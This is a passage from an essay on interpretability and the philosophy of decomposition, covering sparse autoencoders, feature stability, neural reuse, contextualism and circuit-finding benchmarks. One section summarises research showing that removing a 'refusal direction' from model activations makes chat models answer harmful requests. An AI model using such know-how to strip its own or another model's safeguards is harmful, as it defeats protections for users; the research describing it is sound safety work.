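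Both moves can make it too easy to claim a localization after one has failed. Every pattern of activity, even a meaningless one, lies along some direction, so a direction needs independent support before it counts as a working part. Researchers have to rule out that their method created what they found, as cell biologists did with the Golgi apparatus. They can check whether the same features appear when they repeat the search, and whether the model's behaviour depends on them.

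*Toy Models of Superposition* gives a reason to hope that a correct set of parts exists. It suggests that real networks may be noisily simulating larger ones in which features do not interfere. If so, the best parts would be those of the hypothetical larger network, and researchers would be trying to recover them from the real one.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder is the usual tool for this. Researchers first record a model's activations at one place, such as the residual stream after a certain layer, over a large amount of text. They then train a small separate network to rewrite each activation vector *x* as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary:

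$$f_i = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

The first formula is the encoder, which decides how active feature *i* is. The second is the decoder, which multiplies each feature's direction $d_i$ by that amount and adds up the results, along with a constant vector *c*. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

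The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes the autoencoder toward using few features at a time, and λ sets the penalty's weight. In a common variant, TopK, the autoencoder keeps only a fixed number of the most active features, so it needs no penalty. In both cases the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary in advance. The formula doesn't measure whether a feature means anything to people or whether the model uses it, so researchers have to test both afterwards.

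Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used this method to obtain the more than 4,000 features of the one-layer model described earlier. In 2024 Anthropic applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. Both studies found features that people could interpret, but the features differed between dictionaries of different sizes. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe examples from both studies. In the 2023 study, a feature that responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters, split into three in a larger dictionary, for letters, digits and encoded text. In the 2024 study, a larger dictionary had features for particular chemical elements that a smaller one lacked.

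### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting is not necessarily a problem. One dictionary may have a single feature for tokens that start with L while another has separate features for uppercase and lowercase L, just as a biologist can study the hand or its individual fingers. Feature absorption is more troublesome, because a feature that seems to have a clear meaning fails to activate on some inputs where it should.

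Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found absorption by testing whether dictionaries contain features for the first letter of a word. In one dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 2B, a feature was active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". The model could still spell "short" because a different feature, which responded to variants of that word, supplied the first-letter information. This feature's direction contained only a small component of the "starts with S" direction, but the feature was active strongly enough to contribute about as much of that direction as the main feature normally did. Ablating the "short" feature had a large effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. Ablating it without its "starts with S" component had no significant effect.

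The penalty in training explains why this happens. "Short" always starts with S, so a dictionary with two clean features would need both for this word. If the "short" feature also includes the S direction, one feature is enough, and the reconstruction is just as good. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect using artificial data with four known features. When the four were active independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them. When the second was active only if the first was, the autoencoder learned one feature for "the first without the second" and another that combined their directions.

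The researchers found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds released by others. Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and in those that used fewer features at a time.

An absorbed feature fails two of the three tests for a part with its own task. Its operation seems to change from one input to another, and nobody can say exactly when it is active without naming other features. Such dependence between features in a real dictionary is weak evidence that the model is an integrated system, because the autoencoder can produce it. It did so in the artificial data, where the true features simply added up.

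### Looking for canonical units

Leask and colleagues asked whether any dictionary could be canonical, meaning that its features are unique, complete and atomic (impossible to divide further). They trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some features only duplicated what the smaller dictionary already had. Others improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary must have been incomplete. For instance, the dictionary with 1,536 features had a feature for "make sure" that resembled nothing in the smallest dictionary.

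Features in a larger dictionary are often less atomic, so a larger dictionary is not necessarily closer to the truth. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and shape, needs two of them to describe a blue square, while a dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one. The penalty on active features therefore favours the nine combinations, even though the six simpler features contain the same information.

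To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 entries. It represented each direction as a sum of about four simpler ones. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into directions including ones related to science, fame, Germany and words that start with E. Given descriptions of the simpler directions, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. But the second autoencoder accounted for only about 55 percent of the variation in the original directions. The features are therefore partly divisible, but much of their content may not break down this way.

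### Do repeated searches find the same features?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same language model and the same data, in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in another and counted the pair as shared if both their encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction). In Pythia 160M, two autoencoders with about 33,000 features each shared 42 percent of them. In Llama 3 8B, two with 131,000 features each shared 30 percent.

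Both dictionaries describe the same model, so these differences can't come from the model. The unshared features are also hard to dismiss as noise, since people could often interpret them. Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries for Pythia, and about 35 percent of the features in each still appeared in no other. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activations rather than a list of the features the model uses.

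Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reply in *Position* that training dictionaries well can make them much more consistent. On activations from a language model, they reached an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features. This average is not directly comparable with the figures of 30 and 42 percent, which are the shares of features above a similarity threshold. For example, if 60 percent of the features matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.5, the average would be 0.80, but only 60 percent would count as shared.

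Song and colleagues also argue mathematically that if every activation is a sum of a few features, no two such sums are the same, and the data contain enough combinations, then any two dictionaries that reconstruct the data perfectly, with equally few features at a time, must be the same apart from the order and scale of their features. Superposition alone therefore does not rule out a unique answer. They tested this on artificial data with 16 known features in eight dimensions. A TopK autoencoder with a dictionary of the right size recovered the true features with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard autoencoder. For a real model, however, nobody knows the right size or whether the activations have this form. Paulo and Belrose found the opposite ranking in language models, where TopK dictionaries varied more than standard ones.

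The largest of these consistency tests supports parts of both positions. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with about 16,000 features, on one layer of GPT-2. They used a looser matching rule than Paulo and Belrose and compared only the decoder directions. About 52 percent of the features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other autoencoders, while about 10 percent reappeared in almost none. Longer training improved stability only up to a point, and about 8 percent of features were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

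Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed more of the unstable features because those are active less often. They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Very few of the resulting features were stable, but automatic explanations of them could still score well. A feature's stability is therefore better evidence that it reflects something the model learned than a plausible explanation is.

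Even the unstable features were not arbitrary. Their directions differed between dictionaries, but each dictionary's set of directions covered much the same region of the activation space.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues offer a possible explanation for this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026). They found that some concepts in Llama 3.1 8B lie along curves or surfaces. The days of the week, for example, form a loop, like the clocks in the studies of addition. Moving an activation gradually from Wednesday towards Thursday changed the model's output smoothly. A dictionary has to cover such a loop with separate directions, and it can do so in many equally good ways. On this view, the loop is a better candidate for a part than any one feature. These results suggest looking for larger parts, whereas researchers often responded to failed localizations in the brain by looking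 for smaller ones.

Even a stable feature may not have a clear task. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of autoencoders and found that the features with the largest share of the total activation were less interpretable than others and more likely to duplicate one another. Averaging over all features hides this because it gives rarely used and dominant features equal weight. In a typical dictionary, the ten most frequently active features supplied about 8 percent of the activation on an input, and in some dictionaries more than 30 percent.

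Researchers can use sparse autoencoders without believing in canonical units. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that translates activations into text instead, partly because the outputs of sparse autoencoders are still complex.

### Is refusal one direction or several?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues argued that a single direction in a model's activations controls this behaviour. They found it by subtracting the average activations on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. When they removed this direction, models answered harmful requests, and when they added it, models refused harmless ones. The studies of refusal discussed here don't use Bechtel and Richardson's categories, but this account is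 a direct localization because it treats one part, a direction spanning many neurons, as responsible for whether the model refuses. That part may still perform only one step of refusal, since the model also has to recognize that a request is harmful and write the refusal.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) searched for several directions at right angles to one another that control refusal, and whose mixtures, with no negative amounts, also control it. The set of all these mixtures is a cone. With three directions, it resembles the corner of a room, where every line from the corner into the room belongs to the set. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. To check them, they removed 256 sampled directions, one at a time, and measured how often the model then answered harmful requests.

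The cone is still a direct localization, to a larger part, because Wollschläger and colleagues did not assign different subtasks to its dimensions. But their result leaves open the possibility that refusal fits an integrated system better. If removing any one of several directions stops a model from refusing, the directions are probably not backups for one another, and refusal may depend on all of them jointly, like the two signs in the joint code.

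*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) divides refusal into 11 categories and calculates a separate direction for each. Pairs of directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, though a few were almost at right angles. Two directions would have a similarity of 0.5 if each combined a shared component with an equally large component of its own. Even so, adding any of the directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused, including on harmless requests. Using sparse autoencoders, the study found a core of features common to the categories, along with others that shaped the style of refusal in each.

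This account is closest to complex localization, because the core affects whether the model refuses and the other features affect how it refuses. But this division depends on features from sparse autoencoders, so it would be more convincing if an autoencoder trained from a different random start produced the same core.

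## If one part serves many functions, has decomposition failed?

In a complex localization, each part has its own subtask but may also have other jobs. Many neurons in language models respond to unrelated things, and many regions of the brain are active in unrelated tasks. Some philosophers conclude from the brain evidence that decomposition fails for such systems, while others think decomposition only becomes more complicated.

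### Brain regions with many uses

Researchers long associated Broca's area with speech, but it is also active when people prepare movements, recognize other people's actions or listen to music. To find out how often the same brain area is active in different kinds of tasks, Anderson (2010), in *Neural reuse*, combined the results of 1,469 brain-imaging experiments in eleven domains, including vision, language, emotion and mathematics. Each experiment subtracted activity in a control task from activity in the main task. In a language task, for example, this should remove activity that comes merely from seeing the words.

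Anderson divided the cortex into regions in two ways and counted the domains in which each region was active:

| | 66 large regions | 968 small regions |
|---|---|---|
| Active in two or more domains | 98.5% | 91.8% |
| Average number of domains, out of 11 | 9.09 | 4.32 |

The average for the small regions is less than half as high, so some of the overlap in the large regions may come from grouping together smaller ones that differ. The true figure for the small regions could be higher than 4.32, because each had only about eleven recorded activations, which gave few chances to detect activity in many domains. It could also be lower, because Anderson assigned each activation to the region with the nearest centre, up to 13 millimetres away, and probably put some in the wrong region.

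Anderson explains the overlap by neural reuse. When a new ability evolves, it is often easier to use existing circuits than to develop new ones. A circuit may have a single low-level "working" and many higher-level "uses". *The relation between finger gnosis and mathematical ability* compares reuse to building new software from old components. In one of Anderson's examples, a circuit that first supported awareness of the fingers now also helps people work with numbers, perhaps by providing something like a row of places to store values.

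If brain regions have many uses, tasks must differ in how the regions work together. *Allocating structure to function* describes an early study by McIntosh and colleagues of a temporal region and a prefrontal region that both support recognizing faces and paying attention to places. The temporal region interacted strongly with a parietal region when people looked at faces, but in the attention task the parietal region interacted more strongly with the prefrontal one.

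The imaging results show that regions have many uses, but they don't identify any region's working. Anderson's evidence that workings are fixed is indirect. If any small circuit could do any job, the circuits for language could have developed close together, which would have required less wiring. Instead, of the abilities Anderson compared, language draws on the most widely scattered regions.

### Degeneracy

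Neural reuse means that one part has many functions. The converse is degeneracy, which Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally defined in 2001 as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or produce the same output. *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* (de Wit and Matheson, 2022) cites a study in which native speakers of Chinese and of English did simple arithmetic equally well, but with markedly different patterns of brain activity.

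Price and Friston (2002), in *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy*, explain why the two standard methods, brain scans and lesion studies, miss degeneracy. Suppose either of two brain systems is enough for reading a word. In a healthy person both may be active, so a scan can't show that one would be enough. A patient who loses one system may still read normally, so that system seems to have had nothing to do with reading. Price and Friston therefore recommend going back and forth between lesion studies and brain scans, and scanning patients as well as healthy people. In the simulations of *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference*, the sign of degeneracy is a deficit that appears only after a particular combination of lesions.

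According to *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, researchers once hoped to map the brain by using lesions to find which areas are necessary for a behaviour and scans to find which are sufficient. If different systems can produce the same behaviour, there may be no area that is both necessary and sufficient.

The backup heads in GPT-2 Small caused a similar problem by taking over when researchers ablated the name mover heads. Degeneracy is a reason to distrust single ablations, but it isn't an argument against decomposition. If two systems can each produce a behaviour, a researcher can still divide each one into parts with their own tasks.

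### The holist argument

Neural reuse is a more direct challenge, because it suggests that a part may have no single task to discover. Silberstein and Chemero (2012), in *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences*, argue that localization and decomposition define mechanistic explanation, and that some successful explanations in neuroscience use neither. Burnston, in *Getting over Atomism*, reconstructs the reasoning behind this kind of view, which he calls holist. In outline, it is as follows:

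1. In a complex system, what a part does changes with the context, with its interactions with other parts, and with its position in the network.
2. A system is decomposable only if one can specify what each part does with little reference to the rest.
3. Complex systems are therefore not decomposable.
4. Mechanistic explanation requires decomposition.
5. Mechanistic explanation therefore fails for complex systems.

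Holists recommend explaining such systems by the overall pattern of their connections. Burnston discusses a 2018 paper by the philosopher Charles Rathkopf, who uses measures from network mathematics, such as the average distance between two points in the network and the share of shortest routes that pass through a given point. The second measure has helped to explain traffic patterns. Holists accept that mechanistic explanation works for simpler systems, and even for some behaviours of complex ones.

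A mechanist could reject the fourth step and stop requiring decomposition. *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences 2.0*, a sequel to Silberstein and Chemero's paper, argues that this would make "mechanistic" too broad to distinguish one kind of explanation from another. The objection has some force against the minimal definition of a mechanism, because almost any causal explanation of a system's behaviour would then count as mechanistic.

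### Burnston's reply

Burnston keeps the fourth step and rejects the second, which he says holists often leave unstated. He calls the view behind it atomism and defines it by two conditions:

- **Intrinsicality.** One should specify a part's function with limited reference to the system it belongs to.
- **Priority.** One should explain what the system does by the intrinsic functions of its parts.

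"Limited" allows for normal inputs and background conditions. For example, a muscle fibre can move a hand only if the hand is there. But on the atomist view, a change in the background can stop a part from performing its function, not give it a different one. Together, the two conditions imply that each part has one function. If a part had several, we would have to refer to the rest of the system to say when it performs each, so the explanation would no longer start from the parts alone.

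Burnston agrees with the holists that complexity refutes atomism. He proposes a weaker kind of decomposition, contextualism, which also has two conditions. One must be able to say what function a part performs within a given context, and parts must differ in how their functions change between contexts.

One of his examples is MT, an area of the visual cortex that neuroscientists long described as processing motion. MT also represents depth, and animals' judgments of depth change when researchers stimulate it electrically. Researchers can't divide MT into motion cells and depth cells, because 94 percent of its cells respond to both. The two responses are statistically independent, so the area can represent depth when nothing is moving.

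Burnston's main case is multiplexing, a term from communications engineering for sending several signals through one channel. Canolty and colleagues recorded cells in the motor cortex of monkeys while the monkeys either reached for a target or moved a computer cursor by controlling the electrical activity recorded from those cells. The researchers compared each cell's firing with the beta rhythm, a background oscillation of 12 to 30 cycles per second. A cell's firing followed the rhythm differently in the two tasks, and each pattern came back whenever the monkey returned to that task. Burnston concludes that the same cells serve two functions, and that their relation to the rhythm helps determine which one they perform.

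This case is weaker evidence for contextualism than the one about MT, because depth and motion are different kinds of information, while "moving the arm" and "moving the cursor" are uses in Anderson's sense. The experimenters had decided how the cells' activity would move the cursor, so the cells may have had the same working in both tasks. The recordings are also correlational. Burnston acknowledges this about most of the studies he cites, though he mentions an experiment in which disrupting the shared rhythm of two brain regions impaired memory in mice.

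Burnston also challenges Rathkopf's idea that network measures replace decomposition. Ekstrom, Watrous and colleagues ran experiments in which people drove a virtual passenger from shop to shop and later recalled either which shops were close together or which they had visited first. Using measures of the kind Rathkopf describes, the researchers found that a region around the hippocampus was central to the network in both memory tasks, while prefrontal areas were more central for order and parietal areas for distance. They treated these measures as a step towards decomposition, proposing that the region around the hippocampus had the separate function of coordinating the other areas.

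Burnston and the holists agree that brain regions don't have fixed functions that one can state in isolation. They disagree about whether an analysis without such functions should count as decomposition. Burnston's contextualism in effect describes how to decompose an integrated system, as biochemists did with fermentation. Bechtel takes a similar position on the brain.

### What contextualism costs

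A contextualist who discovers a part's function can't expect it to hold in every context, as an atomist can, and has to find out how far it holds. Burnston considers the worry that this will produce only "a hodgepodge of single cases". He answers that researchers can learn which changes of context matter. For example, MT represents depth whether or not anything is moving, so its depth function holds across both kinds of context.

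The work required depends on how many features of the context affect the part. If a situation has ten features, each with two possible values, there are 1,024 contexts. If only two of those features affect the part, the researcher needs to distinguish just four contexts, but doesn't know in advance which two features matter.

When contexts are too many to list, contextualism needs a rule. Suppose a part receives two numbers, *a* and *b*, and outputs their sum in some contexts and their difference in others. One could list the contexts and the part's function in each. But if a signal *s* from elsewhere is +1 in the first kind of context and −1 in the second, a single formula covers them all:

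$$\text{output} = a + s \times b$$

If a short rule describes how a part's function changes with context, the context is one more input. Atomism already allows parts to have inputs, so such a part is hardly a counterexample. If there is no short rule, a list of contexts only records what researchers have already observed. A good test of a contextual decomposition is therefore whether it predicts what a part will do in a context that nobody has tried.

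De Wit and Matheson raise the more serious problem that the boundaries of the parts may also shift with the task. They call this strong contextualism, and distinguish it from weak contextualism, in which fixed parts change their functions. They argue that recent brain research supports the strong version. If they are right, one can still decompose the brain within each context, but it makes little sense to ask how a part's function changes between contexts, because the same part may not exist in both.

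An attention head has the same boundaries and weights for every input, so anything that changes what it does must act through its inputs. A single formula therefore always describes the head's behavior in every context. That formula may still be of little use if it can't be summarized in a short description of how the head contributes to a task.

### One operation in many tasks

Complex localization can easily accommodate a part that performs the same operation in many tasks. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for such parts by comparing the indirect-object circuit with the circuit for a task called Colored Objects. A typical prompt in that task lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, followed by a question about the pencil's colour. They used GPT-2 Medium because GPT-2 Small performed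 poorly on Colored Objects.

"Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models" reports that GPT-2 Medium completes indirect-object sentences with much the same circuit as GPT-2 Small. It uses path patching to find the most important 2 percent of heads for that task and for a second task about the colours of objects. Of the 32 heads on either list, 25 were on both, an overlap of 78 percent. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word (the name "John", or the object "pencil") and mover heads copy the answer from earlier in the text. Some mover heads copy colours as well as names, so the label "name mover" is too narrow for them.

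The two circuits differ mainly in their middle stage. In the indirect-object task, inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name. In Colored Objects, three "content gatherer" heads collect information about which object the question mentions. When Merullo and colleagues blocked these heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6 to 35 percent, about what guessing among three colours would give. Blocking three other randomly chosen heads had almost no effect.

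The inhibition heads were also active in Colored Objects, but they attended to all the colours, including the correct one, and so gave the mover heads no useful guidance. Merullo and colleagues forced them to attend only to the two wrong colours, and did the same with a negative mover head. The results were as follows:

| Heads redirected to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
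| Negative mover head | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The rise in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had to know the right answer to direct the heads' attention to the wrong colours. The result for the negative mover head shows little more than that the head suppresses what it attends to. The inhibition heads provide better evidence, since most of their effect has to come through other heads. When the inhibition heads attended to the wrong colours, the mover heads attended to those colours less, and their direct contribution to the answer roughly tripled. The indirect-object circuit predicts both changes.

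These heads behave as parts should if atomism is true. In Colored Objects, the inhibition heads couldn't perform their usual function because they lacked the input they needed, but they didn't take on a different function. Once they had a suitable target, they did what they do in the indirect-object task.

Not every pair of tasks shares a circuit. Merullo and colleagues report almost no overlap in GPT-2 Small between the indirect-object circuit and a circuit for choosing a number greater than a given one. They acknowledge that nobody has an exact way to measure overlap, so the 78 percent overlap figure depends partly on the cutoff they chose for counting a head as important.

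Later work has found that reuse is partial. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Nainani and colleagues, who varied the wording of the indirect-object prompts and found that the model reused the circuit but added connections to it. In the 2026 paper's own experiment, intervening on heads selected with a task written in symbols also had an effect when the task was in ordinary language. The paper cautions that both versions ended in a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads might process the answer rather than the evidence. The same concern applies to Merullo and colleagues' comparison, since both tasks end by copying a word from the prompt. Their experiment shows that the model reuses a way of selecting and copying a word, which is only part of what either task requires.

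### Different operations in one head

A part that performs unrelated operations is harder to reconcile with decomposition. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes a head that seems to do this, although most of the paper is about one operation that the head applies very widely. A successor head takes an item in an ordered sequence and promotes the next one, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday" or "second" after "first". Gould and colleagues found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters and studied one closely, head 0 in layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B (L12H0).

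One head can handle days, months and numbers because the model represents their positions in a similar way. Gould and colleagues split the vector for "February" into one component for "second in the sequence" and another for "month". When they combined the position component of the Roman numeral "III" with the month component of "January", they got "March", even though they had not used Roman numerals to find the components.

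They also found features for the last digit of an item's position. For example, "2", "32", "February" and "twelve" share a feature. When they removed the feature for 5 from "fifth" and added the one for 7, the head promoted "eighth". Swaps from a lower digit to a higher one worked in 89 percent of cases for the numbers from 20 to 29 and in 53 percent for months, but failed for days and letters. So the head performs one operation across many sequences, though these features explain its behavior on only some of them.

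Gould and colleagues then measured how much L12H0 helped the model predict the next token in 128 random passages of ordinary text. They recognized four kinds of behaviour:

- **Succession.** The head promotes the next item in a sequence.
- **Greater-than.** It promotes a later item that is not the next one, such as "third" after "first".
- **Acronyms.** It attends to a word such as "Defense" and promotes an acronym that ends in the word's first letter, such as "OSD".
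- **Copying.** It promotes a token that has already appeared.

Succession accounted for 38.2 percent of the head's benefit, and 28.7 percent fell into none of the four categories. Greater-than may not be a separate operation, because the head's weights generally favour later items over earlier ones. Acronyms are a better example of a second function, because a word like "Defense" has no successor. A description that covered both incrementing and abbreviating would probably also cover many other heads.

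L12H0 can perform both operations with the same weights. It applies one fixed matrix to the vector of whatever token it attends to, and a matrix can store several unrelated associations, as one did in the rose and steak network.

Contextualism describes this head reasonably well. L12H0 increments when it attends to an item in a sequence, and it abbreviates when it attends to a word in a name that is about to be shortened in the text. This meets Burnston's first condition for those contexts. But the list of contexts is incomplete, and nobody has a rule for what the head does in the unclassified 28.7 percent.

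### Evolution and packing

Brain regions and parts of networks may have many functions for different reasons. Anderson's explanation for brains depends on evolutionary history. If new abilities use existing circuits, older regions should have more uses because they have been available for longer. Anderson treated regions towards the back of the brain as older, which he admits is a simplification, and found that they were active in somewhat more domains (the correlation between a region's position and its number of domains was −0.31).

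Training doesn't have this kind of history, because it adjusts all of a network's weights together. Something like reuse can still happen when a later ability builds on an earlier one, as when induction heads turn into function-vector heads. But superposition, the packing of many features into few dimensions, can happen even if the network learned them all at once.

The two explanations predict different kinds of sharing. If a network reuses a part because its operation is useful elsewhere, the tasks that share it should need the same operation, as the indirect-object and Colored Objects tasks do. If a network reuses a part because it is short of dimensions, the functions that share it can be unrelated, but they should seldom occur together, since they would interfere. L12H0 surprised Gould and colleagues because succession and acronyms, both of which it handles, can compete in the same context.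 After "the First Limited Corporation", for example, a text might continue with either "Second" or "FLC". This is only weak evidence against packing, because packing requires such conflicts to be rare, not impossible.

The cause also affects what a researcher should do next. If a part performs one operation in many tasks, there is nothing to separate. If it has unrelated functions packed together, a better choice of parts might separate them. A researcher could try to split L12H0's matrix into one component for succession and another for acronyms, then remove each in turn. If removing either component left the other's function intact, L12H0 would be better described as two parts with one function each.

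## Does "integrated" describe the network or the limits of our methods?

If a researcher tried to split L12H0 into two parts and failed, it would be hard to say why. The head's functions might really be inseparable, or the researcher might have split the matrix in the wrong way. The same doubt applies to most claims that a trained network is integrated, because they rest on a failure to find parts with stable functions. Such a failure could mean any of three things:

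- The network has no parts with stable functions, however one divides it.
- The parts that researchers have tried so far don't have stable functions, but others might.
- The network has parts with stable functions, but present methods, or human minds, cannot find them.

Only the claim that a network has no suitable parts is about the network alone. Researchers can show by testing that the parts they tried were unsuitable, as Sejnowski and Rosenberg did with NETtalk's units. It is much harder to tell whether suitable parts don't exist or our methods can't find them.

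### Why the record of successes doesn't settle it

Simon suggested that if there are important complex systems without a hierarchy of parts, they may largely escape our observation and understanding. Analysing one would mean following more interactions than we can remember or calculate. He wondered whether we understand the world because it is hierarchical, or whether it only looks hierarchical because we overlook everything else. He thought the first explanation was at least half the truth.

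Simon's remark implies that a network without stable parts and a network whose parts nobody can find would look the same to a researcher. In both cases, every proposed part would turn out to depend on many others. We also can't judge how common decomposable systems are from the systems we already understand, because we would understand the decomposable ones whether they were common or rare.

Lindsey and colleagues, for example, got satisfying insight from their attribution graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In simplified form, that share is the product of two unknown quantities:

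$$\text{share explained} = \text{share with a decomposition} \times \text{share of those that researchers find}$$

A method will succeed on 25 percent of prompts if only a quarter of them involve a decomposable mechanism and the method always finds it. It will also succeed on 25 percent if every prompt involves such a mechanism and the method finds a quarter of them, or if half the prompts involve one and the method finds half of those. To separate how often these mechanisms exist from how often a method finds them, researchers can test their methods on systems they already know how to decompose, where any failure is due to the method.

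### Lesions in a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) did this with the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari console. Another team had photographed the chip and worked out how its roughly 3,500 transistors connect, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all of them. Engineers know how the chip is organized at every level. Transistors form logic gates, gates form adders, and the adders belong to an arithmetic unit, which works alongside separate units that decode instructions and store numbers.

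Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They damaged one transistor at a time by forcing its input high, which left it permanently switched on. Then they checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
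| None | 1,565 |

Jonas and Kording reject the idea of calling some of the 186 transistors "Donkey Kong transistors". These transistors help with simple operations, such as addition, that aren't specific to any game. The 1,560 transistors whose loss stopped every game also don't show that the chip works as an undivided whole. Starting a game requires many of the chip's units, so damage to very different units has the same result. Like Lashley's maze, the test was too broad to distinguish between those units.

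Methods that only record activity did little better. Some transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, but the five that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting it. They also used a statistical method to infer which regions influence one another. It correctly indicated that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in one game it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. An analysis of all the transistors together picked out the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory, which are real features of the chip but don't explain how it computes.

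A system can therefore be highly organized and still look confusing when studied with standard methods. The study is weaker evidence about interpretability research, because researchers have more control over a language model than Jonas and Kording had over the chip. Jonas and Kording say the lesions would have been far more informative if they could have controlled exactly which instructions the chip was executing. Researchers who compare two prompts that differ in a single word have something close to this control. But Jonas and Kording also say it would have helped to know in advance that the chip contains adders, because they could have looked for one, and nobody has a similar list of the components a language model must contain.

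### Transformers with known programs

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, made the same kind of check possible for transformers. They built a compiler that turns a short written program into a transformer's weights. One of their programs calculates what share of the tokens so far are the letter "x". In the compiled model, an MLP marks each token as "x" or not, and then an attention head averages the marks up to each position:

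| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark from the MLP | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average from the attention head | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The network Lindner and colleagues describe is a complex localization by design, though they don't use the term. Each step has its own component, and each variable has directions in the residual stream that nothing else uses.

They then compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They kept the program's weights fixed and trained only the conversion between the larger and smaller spaces, so that the compressed model would carry out the same computation. The compressed models dropped unnecessary features and represented less important ones in superposition. A program with separate steps can therefore run in a network whose individual dimensions have no separate tasks. Someone who studied that network one dimension at a time might wrongly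 call it integrated because they had divided it into the wrong parts.

Compiled models are easy to recognize because most of their weights are zero. To get more realistic test cases, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained transformers to follow known circuits. During training, they swapped activations between inputs in the program, made the same swap in the matching part of the transformer, and rewarded the transformer for responding as the program did. They also swapped activations outside the circuit and penalized any effect on the output, which discouraged those parts from contributing to the task. Of the 86 models in the collection, one follows a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit and the others follow compiled programs.

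Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the models to compare five automatic methods for finding circuits, scoring each on how well it separated the circuit's connections from the rest. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did significantly better than subnetwork probing, which relies on gradients (estimates of how much a small change in each part would affect the result). An earlier comparison, based mostly on circuits found by hand, had shown no significant difference between the two. So the choice of method can affect how much of a circuit researchers recover, even when the circuit certainly exists.

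The ranking may not apply to ordinary models. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their models had very small gradients, possibly because of how they had trained them, which could put some gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. The models are also tiny, and each has only one circuit. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with zero, some parts outside the "known" circuits affected the output. They suggest that these circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that many researchers consider this kind of ablation unreliable.

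All of these models were designed to contain a circuit, so researchers can use them to measure how much of a real circuit a method misses, but not to test whether the method would report a neat circuit in a network that has none.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

A search can also find far too many circuits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough for a computer to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly when everything else was removed. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical step, such as AND or OR. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, 45,543 in total.

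There can be so many because a neuron's activation is a number, while a logical step gives only 0 or 1. A researcher has to choose a cutoff. In a made-up example, suppose that a neuron adds up the two inputs:

| Inputs | Activation | With a cutoff of 0.5 (OR) | With a cutoff of 1.5 (AND) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
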